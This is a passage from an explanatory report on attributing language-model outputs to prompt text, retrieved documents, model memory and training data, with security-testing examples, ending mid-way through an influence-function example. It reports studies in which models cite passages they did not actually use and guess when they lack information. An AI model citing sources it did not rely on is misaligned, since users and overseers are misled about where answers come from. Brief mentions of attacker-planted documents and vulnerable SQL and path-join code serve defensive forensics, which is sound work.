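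A University of Waterloo thesis, *Towards Explainability for Language Models in Security Testing*, applies text-only attribution to fuzz testing, in which a program sends a system many unusual inputs to find faults. A model reads a protocol's documentation and writes the initial test cases, which the thesis traces back to the documents the model retrieved. The thesis uses the standard for FTP, an old file-transfer protocol, and two invented protocols, which a model can't have learned about in training. The explanations did better than random data in statistical tests, but some were unexpected, and the thesis concludes that the method needs tuning.

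All this deleting and rerunning can require hundreds of queries for each prompt. In August 2026, Rezaee and colleagues presented a method that does nearly all the querying in advance. They collect prompts and responses from the target model and train a surrogate, a much smaller model that learns which prompt and response sentences belong together. The surrogate gives each prompt $x$ and response $y$ a number called the energy, $E(x, y)$, which is low when the two match. Training resembles an identity parade, in which the surrogate has to pick the real pair from a group of false ones by minimising

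$$-\log\frac{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}}{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau} + \sum_{(x',y')} e^{-E(x',y')/\tau}}$$

The sum covers the false pairs $(x', y')$, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between energies. Some false pairs contain responses from people or other models, which teaches the surrogate the target's style. Others combine parts of different conversations, which teaches it to connect particular sentences.

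A second network, the interpreter, then learns to give each prompt sentence a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1. For the output sentence in question, $y_T$, it minimises

$$E(m \odot x,\; y_T) \;-\; E((1-m) \odot x,\; y_T) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each sentence's vector by its weight. The first term rewards the interpreter for choosing sentences that match the output. The second rewards it for leaving behind sentences that don't match, and the third for choosing few sentences. Once trained, the interpreter needs no further queries to the target model.

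Rezaee and colleagues tested the choices by running the target model with only the chosen sentences, and then with only the others. A separate model scored how well each new text supported the original sentence, from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. For biographies that Llama 3.1 8B wrote from lists of facts, the average score was 0.620 with the chosen sentences and 0.512 without them, a gap of 0.108. Random choices gave a gap of −0.244. A text-only version of LIME, the older removal method that ContextCite builds on, did slightly better, with a gap of 0.131. It also did slightly better with Gemma 2 9B, where its gap was 0.250, compared with 0.228.

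The surrogate's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer queries when there are many prompts to explain. LIME used 1,000 queries for each prompt, while the surrogate needed 20,000 in total, so the surrogate uses fewer for more than 20 prompts. But the surrogates in the study were specific to one task, and a team would probably have to retrain one whenever the provider changed the model.

Fuzzy string matching, a much simpler method that looks for facts in the prompt that resemble the output, also did well on some measures. With Llama, its gap on the main measure was only 0.060. When the researchers instead measured how similar the new texts were to the original sentence, string matching scored 0.240 and the surrogate 0.023. They attribute the difference to direct overlap in wording. Models often copy, though, so a text search is still worth trying first.

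Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as "observational attribution rather than causal modeling". The surrogate learns which sentences tend to occur together, which can mislead. For example, if prompts that include the sentence "follow our secure coding standard" are usually followed by queries with placeholders, the interpreter may attribute a placeholder to that sentence even when the model would have written it anyway. The bank can check this only by removing the sentence and running the target model again.

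### Objections to removal and attention

Removing text can produce a prompt unlike any the model would normally receive. Deleting a line from a source file, for example, may break the code, and the model may react to the broken code instead of the missing content. Wang and colleagues argue in *AttnTrace* that changes in length also affect the probabilities, and suspect that this is why removal-based methods did worse in their tests.

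*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* gives an example in which the model has to work out how many hours two people need to finish a jigsaw puzzle. The correct answer is one. When the researchers removed the number of pieces and the people's speeds, the model could no longer calculate the answer, so it guessed small numbers of hours. Whenever it guessed one, the test would record no change, and the figures that determine the answer would look unimportant.

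How serious this is depends on what the investigator removes. A prompt missing one retrieved document is still natural, since the search program could have failed to fetch it. If an attacker planted the document, removing it also shows the investigator what the model would have done without it. A prompt with half its sentences removed at random is much less natural. Replacing a passage is often better than deleting it. For example, the bank could rewrite the old function to use a placeholder, which leaves the file working and almost the same length.

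Researchers have also tried technical fixes. Rezaee and colleagues' method can periodically query the target model with shortened prompts and retrain the surrogate on the responses, so that it learns what such prompts produce. Liaw and colleagues reduce the attention a token receives instead of deleting the token, but they note that there is no consensus on how to do this, and some methods may not satisfy the stability assumption.

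The dispute over attention goes back to 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* and Wiegreffe and Pinter published *Attention is not not Explanation*. A high attention weight doesn't show whether the corresponding value vector contained useful information or whether later layers used it. After a few layers, each vector also contains information from earlier positions, so attention to a full stop may draw on information from the sentence before it. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why AttnTrace works better when it concentrates on a few tokens.

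Test results are mixed on whether attention can identify the passages that led to an output. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments, average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. AttnTrace's changes made attention far more accurate at finding planted text, but planted text is an unusually obvious cause. For an ordinary output, such as a query that copies the style of older code, nobody has a list of the correct passages to check the results against.

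The bank doesn't need to settle the dispute if it uses attention only to draw up a shortlist. If AttnTrace picks the old function and the wiki page, the bank can replace the unsafe code in both and run the original model again. Fifty runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a fall in unsafe queries from 25% to 5%.

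## Telling retrieved evidence from the model's memory

When a model answers a question about a vulnerability, the answer may have come from a retrieved document, from the model's weights, or from both. A citation beside the answer doesn't establish which source the model used. An investigator can delete or rewrite any passage in the prompt, but not what the model learned in training.

Suppose a security team asks which version of a mail server fixes a well-known flaw. The search program fetches the vendor's advisory, which gives version 4.2, and the model answers "4.2" and cites the advisory. A reader could take the citation to mean that the advisory supports the answer, that the model received the advisory, or that the advisory caused the answer. The team can confirm the first by reading the advisory and the second by checking its logs. Neither check shows that the advisory caused the answer,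 because the model may have learned "4.2" in training well enough to give that answer whatever the advisory contained.

If a model answers from memory but cites a retrieved advisory, nobody would notice while the two agree. If the vendor then finds that version 4.2 didn't fully fix the flaw and changes the fixed version in the advisory to 4.3, the model may still answer 4.2 and cite the advisory.

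*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document was also in the context and had a causal effect on the statement. But *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for how well a citation supports a claim, so a vendor that advertises faithful citations may have tested only for support. *ProvenAI* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by separately scoring whether the answer is right, whether the citations match the expected documents, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

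### Guessing from memory

Models can answer correctly from memory, but they often answer even when they lack the information. Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025), in *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, asked Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B how an attacker could exploit CVE-2024-5756, giving it only this number from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Gemma described a flaw that lets an attacker run code remotely in VMware ESXi, software for running virtual machines. CVE-2024-5756 is an SQL injection flaw in an email plugin for WordPress, so a team that relied on this answer would have patched the wrong system.

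Newer models also guess. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question, not how often its answers are wrong overall. If a model with a 59% rate answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and decline the rest.

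A model can know a great deal and still guess often. GPT-6 Astra did so on a test run by Artificial Analysis (2026), where its factual accuracy was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis measured guessing rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for Astra. The test covers a broad range of topics, and the rates for questions about vulnerabilities could be quite different.

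Retrieval is supposed to make guessing unnecessary by supplying the facts. That only helps if the model uses them.

### Citations that follow the wording

Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for when a model produces an answer from memory and then cites a document that seems to fit. They looked for it in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The model answered questions from five retrieved passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a passage the model hadn't cited for it, and asked the question again.

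When they added the phrase to an unrelated passage, the model cited that passage for the phrase in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These percentages cover only answers in which the original phrase appeared again.

The paper's test measured how often a planted phrase attracted a citation. It didn't measure how often ordinary citations misstate where an answer came from, so the abstract's claim of a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations" is too strong.

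In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article was still in the context.

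With four planted words, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are much lower than those in Wallat and colleagues' test, but it is hard to say why because the model, prompt and scoring all differed.

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Under a loose scoring rule, which counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited all of these passages when nothing had been planted and 79 to 90% of them after the planting, so the high rate can't be attributed to the planting.

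Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The rewards depended on the answers, not on whether the agents cited the right passage.

These tests are good evidence that citations partly follow matching words, but they don't show that the answers came from memory. The model may well have read about the Joker in the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the doctored passage contains the claim's words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

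### Changing a fact in the documents

The most recent measurement, *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, November 2026), tests for memory more directly by changing the documents, as the vendor changed the mail-server advisory. The researchers had a model answer a question from five passages, found a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. The answer depended on the passages if the model gave the false number, and came from memory if it repeated the original.

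They ran this test on six open-weight models, with 800 questions each. Among the answers they could classify, the share from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for a larger one (14 billion). It was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation did not help tell the two apart.

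The rates depend on how implausible the false number is. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the date was moved by two to five years, and in 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. Changing "4.2" to "4.3" in an advisory is a small edit, so the lower rate may be the better guide. Nobody has tested this on advisories or on the largest current models, though.

Qwen2.5-14B's answers included the false number, the number the model had learned, and a warning that the source seemed wrong in about a quarter of all its records. A security team would probably find this more useful than either number alone, because the warning prompts someone to check. The other five models gave such answers six times in total.

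Abbas and colleagues then looked for methods that could recognise answers drawn from the model's memory without editing the documents and asking again. They scored each method on how well it ranked claims from memory above claims from the passages, where guessing would score 0.5.

Programs that check whether a passage supports a claim did no better than guessing. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the problem itself, since a model answering from memory will cite a passage that agrees with it. That is a good argument about ordinary use, where the advisory and the model's memory both give the same number, such as 4.2, but it doesn't explain the test result, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage. The checking programs must also have been weak, since a plain text search for the number would have separated answers based on the passage from answers based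 on memory almost perfectly.

Methods that delete passages did little better, scoring 0.54 to 0.67 for leave-one-out and 0.51 for ContextCite on the one model where the researchers ran it. When the model also remembers the information in a passage, deleting the passage may leave the answer just as likely, whether or not the model had been using the passage.

The best methods, which averaged 0.79, compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages. Even these methods mostly detect what a model has memorized rather than what it used to answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 claims, but it still followed the edited passage for 191 of them.

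At best, 45% of the claims a detector flagged really came from memory. Abbas and colleagues conclude that it isn't accurate enough to act on, but this depends on the cost of each mistake. If missing a claim from memory costs $c$ times as much as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile when the share of correct flags exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+c}$$

The threshold for flagging a claim is 50% if a team considers a missed claim and a false alarm equally bad, and 25% if it considers a missed claim three times as bad. With the three-to-one weighting, flagging would have reduced the weighted total of mistakes by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by no more than about 7% for the other models.

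The detector needs token probabilities, which the leading closed models don't provide, according to Abbas and colleagues. The substitution test needs only text, so a team can run it on a hosted model with a test copy of its own documents. The team should change the version number everywhere in the copy, including in titles. Abbas and colleagues originally left the titles unchanged, so models could read the true number there, and this roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory.

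*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't show whether a citation is faithful, so researchers have to look inside the model. That is true of how the model chose the citation, but the team can still learn from inputs and outputs whether the version number in the answer follows the advisory.

### How LEA divides up an answer

Fayyazi and colleagues developed LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA) for vulnerability analysis. It attributes one share of an answer to the question, one to the retrieved text and one to the model's internal knowledge.

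LEA works with the model's hidden states, which are the token vectors inside it. A vector is linearly dependent on a group of others if multiplying each of them by some number and adding the results can give exactly that vector. The rank of a group is the number of independent vectors in it. Adding a vector raises the rank by one if it is independent of the group and leaves the rank unchanged otherwise.

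For each token in the answer, LEA checks whether adding its vector to the question's vectors raises their rank, then repeats the check with the retrieved text's vectors included. Suppose the question has two tokens, with vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the retrieved text has one, with vector (0, 0, 1, 0).

| Vector of a token in the answer | Raises the rank without the retrieved text? | Raises it with the retrieved text? | LEA credits |
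|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5, 0, 0) | No | No | The question |
| (0, 1, 3, 0) | Yes | No | The retrieved text |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | Yes | Yes | Internal knowledge |

The fourth combination can't occur, because extra vectors never make a dependent vector independent. Let $\delta_i$ be 1 if token $i$ raises the rank without the retrieved text and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\delta'_i$ be the same with the retrieved text. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the retrieved share is

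$$A_{\text{retrieved}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \delta_i\,(1-\delta'_i)$$

and the internal share is the average of $\delta_i\delta'_i$. The question gets the rest.

The paper's example is CVE-2025-30066, which concerns a compromised add-on for GitHub's build system. LEA attributed 61% of the answer to the retrieved text, 26% to the model's internal knowledge and 13% to the question.

LEA uses the vectors from layer 0, before the first round of attention. In the CVE-2025-30066 example, with the retrieved text included, only about half of these vectors were independent. The share rose to between 88 and 98% in the next layers and 100% after that, which left no dependence between tokens for the method to measure.

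### The test on 500 vulnerabilities

Fayyazi and colleagues tested LEA on 500 serious vulnerabilities, 50 from each year from 2016 to 2025, with Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model had to explain how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, given only its CVE number and one of four kinds of context:

- no document
- a generic document, which explained what a CVE is
- a valid document, the correct description from the US National Vulnerability Database
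- an incorrect document, the description of a different vulnerability

They then used the retrieved share to separate answers based on valid descriptions from those based on generic text or nothing. For this step they ignored common words such as "the", and tokens that the document hadn't made more likely. If the retrieved share exceeded about 12 or 13%, they classed the answer as based on a valid description. On cases held back for testing, this was right 95.7% of the time for Gemma, 96.7% for Mistral and 92.7% for Llama. Always guessing "not valid" would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

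That is accurate, but a team with good logs already knows whether it supplied a specific description, a general definition or nothing. The accuracy figures also exclude answers based on incorrect documents.

### What the shares mean

Pang and colleagues define tracing an output to external documents as measuring how the output's probability changes when the documents change. The rank test instead checks for linear dependence between the vectors of a finished answer and those of a text, which need not be one the model received. It doesn't measure the counterfactual effect of giving the model a different document.

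Fayyazi and colleagues' results for CVE-2024-5756, a WordPress flaw, show the problem. The researchers compared four of Gemma's answers with the correct description of the flaw, regardless of what Gemma had been given when it wrote each answer.

| What Gemma received | What it described | Question | Retrieved text | Internal knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | A flaw in VMware ESXi | 9% | 18% | 73% |
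| A definition of CVE | The same VMware flaw | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| The wrong vulnerability | A flaw in a different WordPress plugin | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| The correct description | The correct flaw | 10% | 55% | 35% |

Gemma received no document before writing its first answer about VMware, yet LEA attributed 18% of that answer to the correct description. Because the model never saw that description, the 18% must come from overlap between the two texts.

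LEA may measure little more than shared words. Layer-0 vectors in these models contain thousands of numbers, and the prompts and answers were short, so one token's vector will hardly ever be an exact linear combination of the vectors of different tokens. All three models add word-order information later, inside the attention step, so a repeated token has the same layer-0 vector each time. The rank test is therefore probably close to a check of whether each token in the answer already appears in the question or the document. Repeated tokens would also explain why only about half of the layer-0 vectors were independent.

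If so, LEA doesn't solve the problem that led Fayyazi and colleagues to use rank. They wanted a method that could recognise that "malicious commit" and "backdoor commit" can mean the same thing, but "malicious" and "backdoor" have different layer-0 vectors. LEA would give a high internal share to an answer that paraphrased the advisory, even if every fact came from the advisory, and a high retrieved share to an answer from memory that happened to use the advisory's wording.

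Fayyazi and colleagues use token probabilities as a filter, which are closer to causal evidence. In one answer, the probability of the word "exploits" rose from 0.001 without the document to 0.770 with it. Wording affects this measure too, because the model might have expressed the same idea with another word.

LEA also needs the model's hidden states, so customers of closed hosted models can't run it as published. But if LEA mostly detects repeated tokens, they could get similar shares by counting the words the answer has in common with the question and the document.

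### When the search finds the wrong document

A high retrieved share is reassuring only if the retrieved document was correct. Fayyazi and colleagues based their incorrect documents on a mistake they had seen in ChatGPT's web search. When they asked about CVE-2027-30066, which doesn't exist, the search often returned vulnerabilities from other years whose numbers also ended in 30066.

The three models received descriptions with this kind of mismatch, and each answer was measured against the description the model had received. The shares were almost the same as for valid descriptions, for both old and new vulnerabilities. The models had usually accepted the wrong description and based their explanations on it. The catalogue has more than 300,000 vulnerabilities, so a model is unlikely to remember enough about most of them to notice the mismatch.

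A substitution test would not reveal this mistake either, because an answer based on the wrong document will also change when that document is edited. The search software can prevent the mistake more simply by comparing the CVE number in the question with the one on the retrieved record before the model runs.

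## Finding training text that resembles an output

When nothing in the prompt explains a model's output, the cause may lie in the model's training data. The simplest way to look for it is to search that data for text that resembles the output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo et al., 2026) calls this provenance tracking and defines it as identifying documents in a known corpus that a piece of generated code may have come from. A document can resemble an output without having affected it. Estimating a document's effect requires different methods that take much more computation.

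### Searching for exact matches

*OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that finds passages in answers from the institute's Olmo models that appear word for word in the models' training data. For the largest model it covers, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading through all of this text for every answer would take far too long, so the team sorts it in advance.

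The index takes every position in the corpus and lists the text that runs from there to the end, in alphabetical order. If the whole corpus were "build the query from the name", the list would be:

1. build the query from the name
2. from the name
3. name
4. query from the name
5. the name
6. the query from the name

Suppose an answer contains "the query string". The software finds where this phrase would go in the list, just after entry 6. Entries that begin with the same words sit together, so the longest match, here "the query", must be with a neighbouring entry. Each step of the lookup halves the part of the list left to search, so even with trillions of tokens it takes about 40 steps.

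OLMoTrace searches the training data for the longest exact match starting at each token in the answer, and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. A match can't continue past the end of a sentence or line. The tool keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, favouring those that are long or contain rare tokens. For each match, it fetches up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It then ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the prompt and answer. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and documents took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

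The ranking helps because an exact match can come from a document on a different topic. Even so, a judge model rated only 63% of the top-ranked documents as on topic.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true. In one of their examples, a model solving a competition problem calculated that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and OLMoTrace found the same line of working in the training data. The model may have copied it, but anyone doing that calculation would write much the same line. A match is stronger evidence of copying when the text is arbitrary. If the stray IP addresses in the generated Snort rules also appeared in rules in the training data, but not in the prompt, memorisation would be the likely explanation.

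Exact search is reliable when the text hasn't changed. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) presents SimpleTrace, an open-source version of the same matching procedure. It found the source document for 357 of 360 test passages built from documents in three corpora.

### Why code is harder

Programmers adapt code to its surroundings, and so do models. Suppose the training data contains this function:

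```python
def find_customer(cursor, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchone()
```

A hospital's coding assistant might write:

```python
def get_patient(db, surname):
    sql = "SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
    db.execute(sql)
    return db.fetchone()
```

The structure and the vulnerability are the same, but an exact search would find only fragments such as `SELECT * FROM` and `fetchone()`, which appear in very many files. Researchers sort copied code, or clones, into four types.

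| Clone type | What differs from the original | Example based on the customer lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 1, exact | Only spacing, comments and layout | The same function with a comment added |
| 2, renamed | Names, fixed values or data types | The hospital's function |
| 3, near-miss | Some statements | A version that first checks for an empty name |
| 4, semantic | The whole implementation | A version that loads every customer and compares the names in a loop |

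Gurioli and colleagues search only for the first two types, because only those have a source to find. If a model writes the lookup with an extra check, it may have altered one particular file or combined patterns from thousands of files, and in the second case there is no correct file for the search to return.

### Comparing fingerprints

Winnowing, an older method for detecting plagiarised code, handles renaming by comparing many small pieces. It removes comments and spaces, then computes a numerical hash of every run of five characters. It keeps the smallest hash in every group of four consecutive hashes as a fingerprint of the file. If the hashes begin 77, 12, 50, 31, 90, 8, the first three groups have minimums of 12, 12 and 8, so the method keeps 12 and 8. Any eight characters in a row produce one complete group, so two files that share such a run share at least one fingerprint.

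The similarity of two files with fingerprint sets $A$ and $B$ is the share of all their fingerprints that they have in common:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Changing `name` to `surname` alters the fingerprints around that word and leaves the rest alone, so a renamed copy still resembles its source.

This score works poorly for short fragments. Suppose a fragment has 20 fingerprints, all of which occur in its true source, a long file with 200. The score is 20/200, or 0.10. An unrelated short file with 30 fingerprints, 10 of them shared with the fragment, scores 10/40, or 0.25, and ranks above the true source.

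Winnowing is also slow on a large corpus, since the search time grows roughly in proportion to the number of files. Gurioli and colleagues therefore built HybridSourceTracker, which runs a faster search first. It uses a 300-million-parameter model to turn each piece of code into a vector of 1,024 numbers. They trained this model on pairs of 60-token fragments and the complete snippets they came from, so that each fragment's vector would be close to its own snippet's and far from those of other snippets. When someone submits a fragment, a database finds the 100 snippets with the closest vectors without checking every snippet in the corpus, and HybridSourceTracker then ranks these 100 by their fingerprints.

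### Results by length

The team used 10 million snippets from The Stack v2, an open collection of code that was part of the training data for StarCoder2, and set aside a tenth of them for testing. They used fragments of the test snippets as queries, renamed some identifiers in half of the queries, and searched for each query's source among 100,000 snippets. The table gives average scores, where a query scores 100 if its true source ranks first, 50 if it ranks second, 33 if it ranks third, and so on. The OLMoTrace figures cover only queries with renamed identifiers.

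| Fragment length in tokens | Winnowing | HybridSourceTracker | OLMoTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| 15 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 31.4 |
| 30 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 39.2 |
| 60 | 84.2 | 89.6 | 44.3 |
| 120 | 91.3 | 95.4 | 53.4 |
| 240 | 95.4 | 98.2 | 59.1 |
| 480 | 97.8 | 99.3 | 67.3 |

The paper's abstract reports that HybridSourceTracker beats Winnowing by "up to 5.4%" from 60 tokens upward. The gain is 5.4 percentage points at 60 tokens (six or seven lines of code) and shrinks to 1.5 points at 480, so the main benefit is speed. With 7 or 15 tokens, HybridSourceTracker does worse than Winnowing, probably because the true source often isn't among the 100 candidates. This matters for security because a vulnerable line may be only 15 tokens long, and at that length all three methods ranked the true source first less than half the time.

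Gurioli and colleagues attribute OLMoTrace's low scores on longer fragments to renaming, since each new name breaks a match in two. Renaming is surely part of the reason, but they did little of it. Their program considered only words of at least four characters that appeared at least three times, and replaced each with a probability of 20%. In `find_customer`, only `cursor` and `name` qualify, so the program would leave the function unchanged 64% of the time. OLMoTrace also doesn't let a match continue past the end of a line, which may have lowered the scores too, because it cuts even unaltered code into short pieces. A test on unaltered fragments would separate the two causes.

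The scores for HybridSourceTracker are probably higher than a security team would get. Every query was a fragment of a file in the collection, so it had a source to find, but code written by a model may not have one. Real training sets also contain billions of snippets, and larger collections made both Winnowing and the vector search less accurate.

According to the abstract, when HybridSourceTracker missed the true source, many of the snippets it found were "still highly similar" to that source. A judge model rated from 1 to 5 how clearly each query derived from the returned snippet. The wrong snippets averaged 1.4 for the shortest fragments and 2.6 for the longest, while true sources averaged 3.5 and 4.9. Most of the wrong snippets were therefore only loosely related to the query.

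### The right topic but the wrong document

When a model gives a factual answer, a search for its source can return a document on the right subject that doesn't contain the fact. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a test for this in *DataDignity*. They used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about things that don't exist, then further trained nine open-weight models on them. They asked each model questions that the articles answered, and tried to find the right article from the model's reply.

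The test also includes "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject, names and much of its wording but remove or change the facts that answer the questions. The anti-document for an article about an invented bridge, for example, might leave out the year the bridge opened. A method that ranked it highly for a question about that year would be matching the topic rather than the answer.

Li and colleagues counted how often the right article, or a paraphrase of it, was among the top ten results. The best of eleven existing search methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question, averaged 37.3%. A ranking program they trained for the purpose averaged 52.2%, with 77.2% on plain questions but only 17.7% on indirect ones. MinHash compares hashed runs of words, much as Winnowing compares fingerprints. It found the right article no more than 0.1% of the time for two of the larger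 models, because a reply of a few words shares almost no runs of words with a full article.

Li and colleagues trained the ranking program on replies whose source articles they knew, because they had written the questions from those articles. An investigator wouldn't have this advantage. They call the task training data attribution, but say that a high rank is not a definitive causal claim. In their test, it is fairly safe to infer that the model learned an answer from the article containing it, because the facts were invented. That inference is less safe for a real vulnerability, because hundreds of advisories, blog posts and forum threads may give the same version number.

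### Who can run these searches

All of these methods need the training corpus, or at least an index of it. Anyone can get the data for Olmo, Apertus and StarCoder2. The Stack v2, which was used to train StarCoder2, is particularly useful because each file comes with its repository, commit dates and detected licences, so a match leads to a project's history. A company that has fine-tuned its own model can search the examples it used, but not the data used to train the original model.

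A developer could let people search its corpus without publishing it, and Gurioli and colleagues propose a searchable index as the minimum. Some products already give source links for generated code, but these links may not come from the training data. Gurioli and colleagues cite a study by Bifolco and colleagues, who found that up to 48% of Gemini's links were unrelated to the code and suspected that the links came from ordinary search engines.

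EU law requires less than an index. Article 53 of the AI Act obliges the providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain:

- the names of large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public data of that type
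- the top 10% of the internet domains that the provider scraped, by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer)
- the overall amount of each type of data, in one of three very broad bands
- the names of any models on the market that generated synthetic training data

The summary doesn't have to list individual works or give the proportions of the mix. The Commission says it balanced the rights of copyright holders and others against trade secrets. Even a complete summary would be of little use for tracing code, because it might list github.com, which had more than 254 million public repositories in April 2025.

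Actual summaries contain less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. It mentions source code only as a category. Under the heading for domain names, it describes kinds of site, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", without naming any. It also discloses that some of the training data was generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, whose own training data is secret too.

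OpenAI is not unusual in this. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most had also not said which version of Common Crawl they used, without which outsiders cannot tell which pages the model was trained on.

The number of summaries has grown quickly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January, none from a major provider. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80, along with 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. Its highest grades go to small, open developers such as Pleias, while GPT-6 Astra gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The EU's AI Office can now fine providers that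 don't comply. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### A vulnerability with 1,756 copies

Even with the full corpus, a search may find too many sources to be useful. Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, studied a few lines of JavaScript that many developers use to make a simple file server. The vulnerable line is:

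`const filename = path.join(process.cwd(), uri)`

The code joins the server's folder to whatever path a visitor requests. If the folder is `/home/myapp` and the visitor requests `../../etc/passwd`, each pair of dots moves up one folder, and the server sends back a system file that lists the machine's user accounts. Web browsers usually remove these dots before sending a request, which may be why developers think the code is safe, but an attacker can use a program that leaves them in.

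Akhoundali and colleagues found 1,756 GitHub projects that they could exploit through this pattern. The pattern first appeared around 2010 and spread between developer forums and tutorials. Popular chatbots reproduced it even when the researchers asked for secure code.

Suppose the bank's coding assistant writes this file server, and the bank has the model's entire training corpus. An exact search would return the files that happen to use the same variable names, and OLMoTrace would pick ten of them at random. If the assistant had written `file` instead of `filename`, the search would have returned different projects. HybridSourceTracker would rank the file closest in wording and length first. None of these files is much more likely to be the cause than the hundreds of others, and a model trained without the top match would probably write the same code. Finding the oldest copy wouldn't identify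 the cause either, because the model may have learned the pattern entirely from later copies.

The bank can still use the number of matches to estimate how common the mistake is. The index behind OLMoTrace can count how often a line occurs, and someone could read a sample of the matching files to see how many check that the requested path stays inside the folder. If few of them do, other models trained on public code will probably make the same mistake, so the bank should look for the pattern in all its generated code, not only this assistant's. It can do that without a training corpus. Akhoundali and colleagues found their 1,756 projects by scanning code with Semgrep and then attacking each suspect program in an isolated container.

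## Estimating which training data caused an output

Training data attribution tries to score each training example by how much it contributed to an output, usually by estimating how the output would change if the developer retrained the model without that example. For the bank's model, the effect of one database tutorial would be the resulting change in the probability of the quotation mark. Searching the training data for similar text can't show whether the model would have written its unsafe query without that text.

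Retraining a large model without each document in turn is impractical, so researchers estimate a document's effect on an output from the finished model or from records of its training.

### Influence functions

The best-known estimate is the influence function, a formula from statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. A short list of numbers is enough to show how it works. Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and training picks the value that minimises the average loss over the examples 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, where the loss for an example $z$ is

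$$L(\theta, z) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$$

The best value is the mean, 10. Without the 30, it would be 5.

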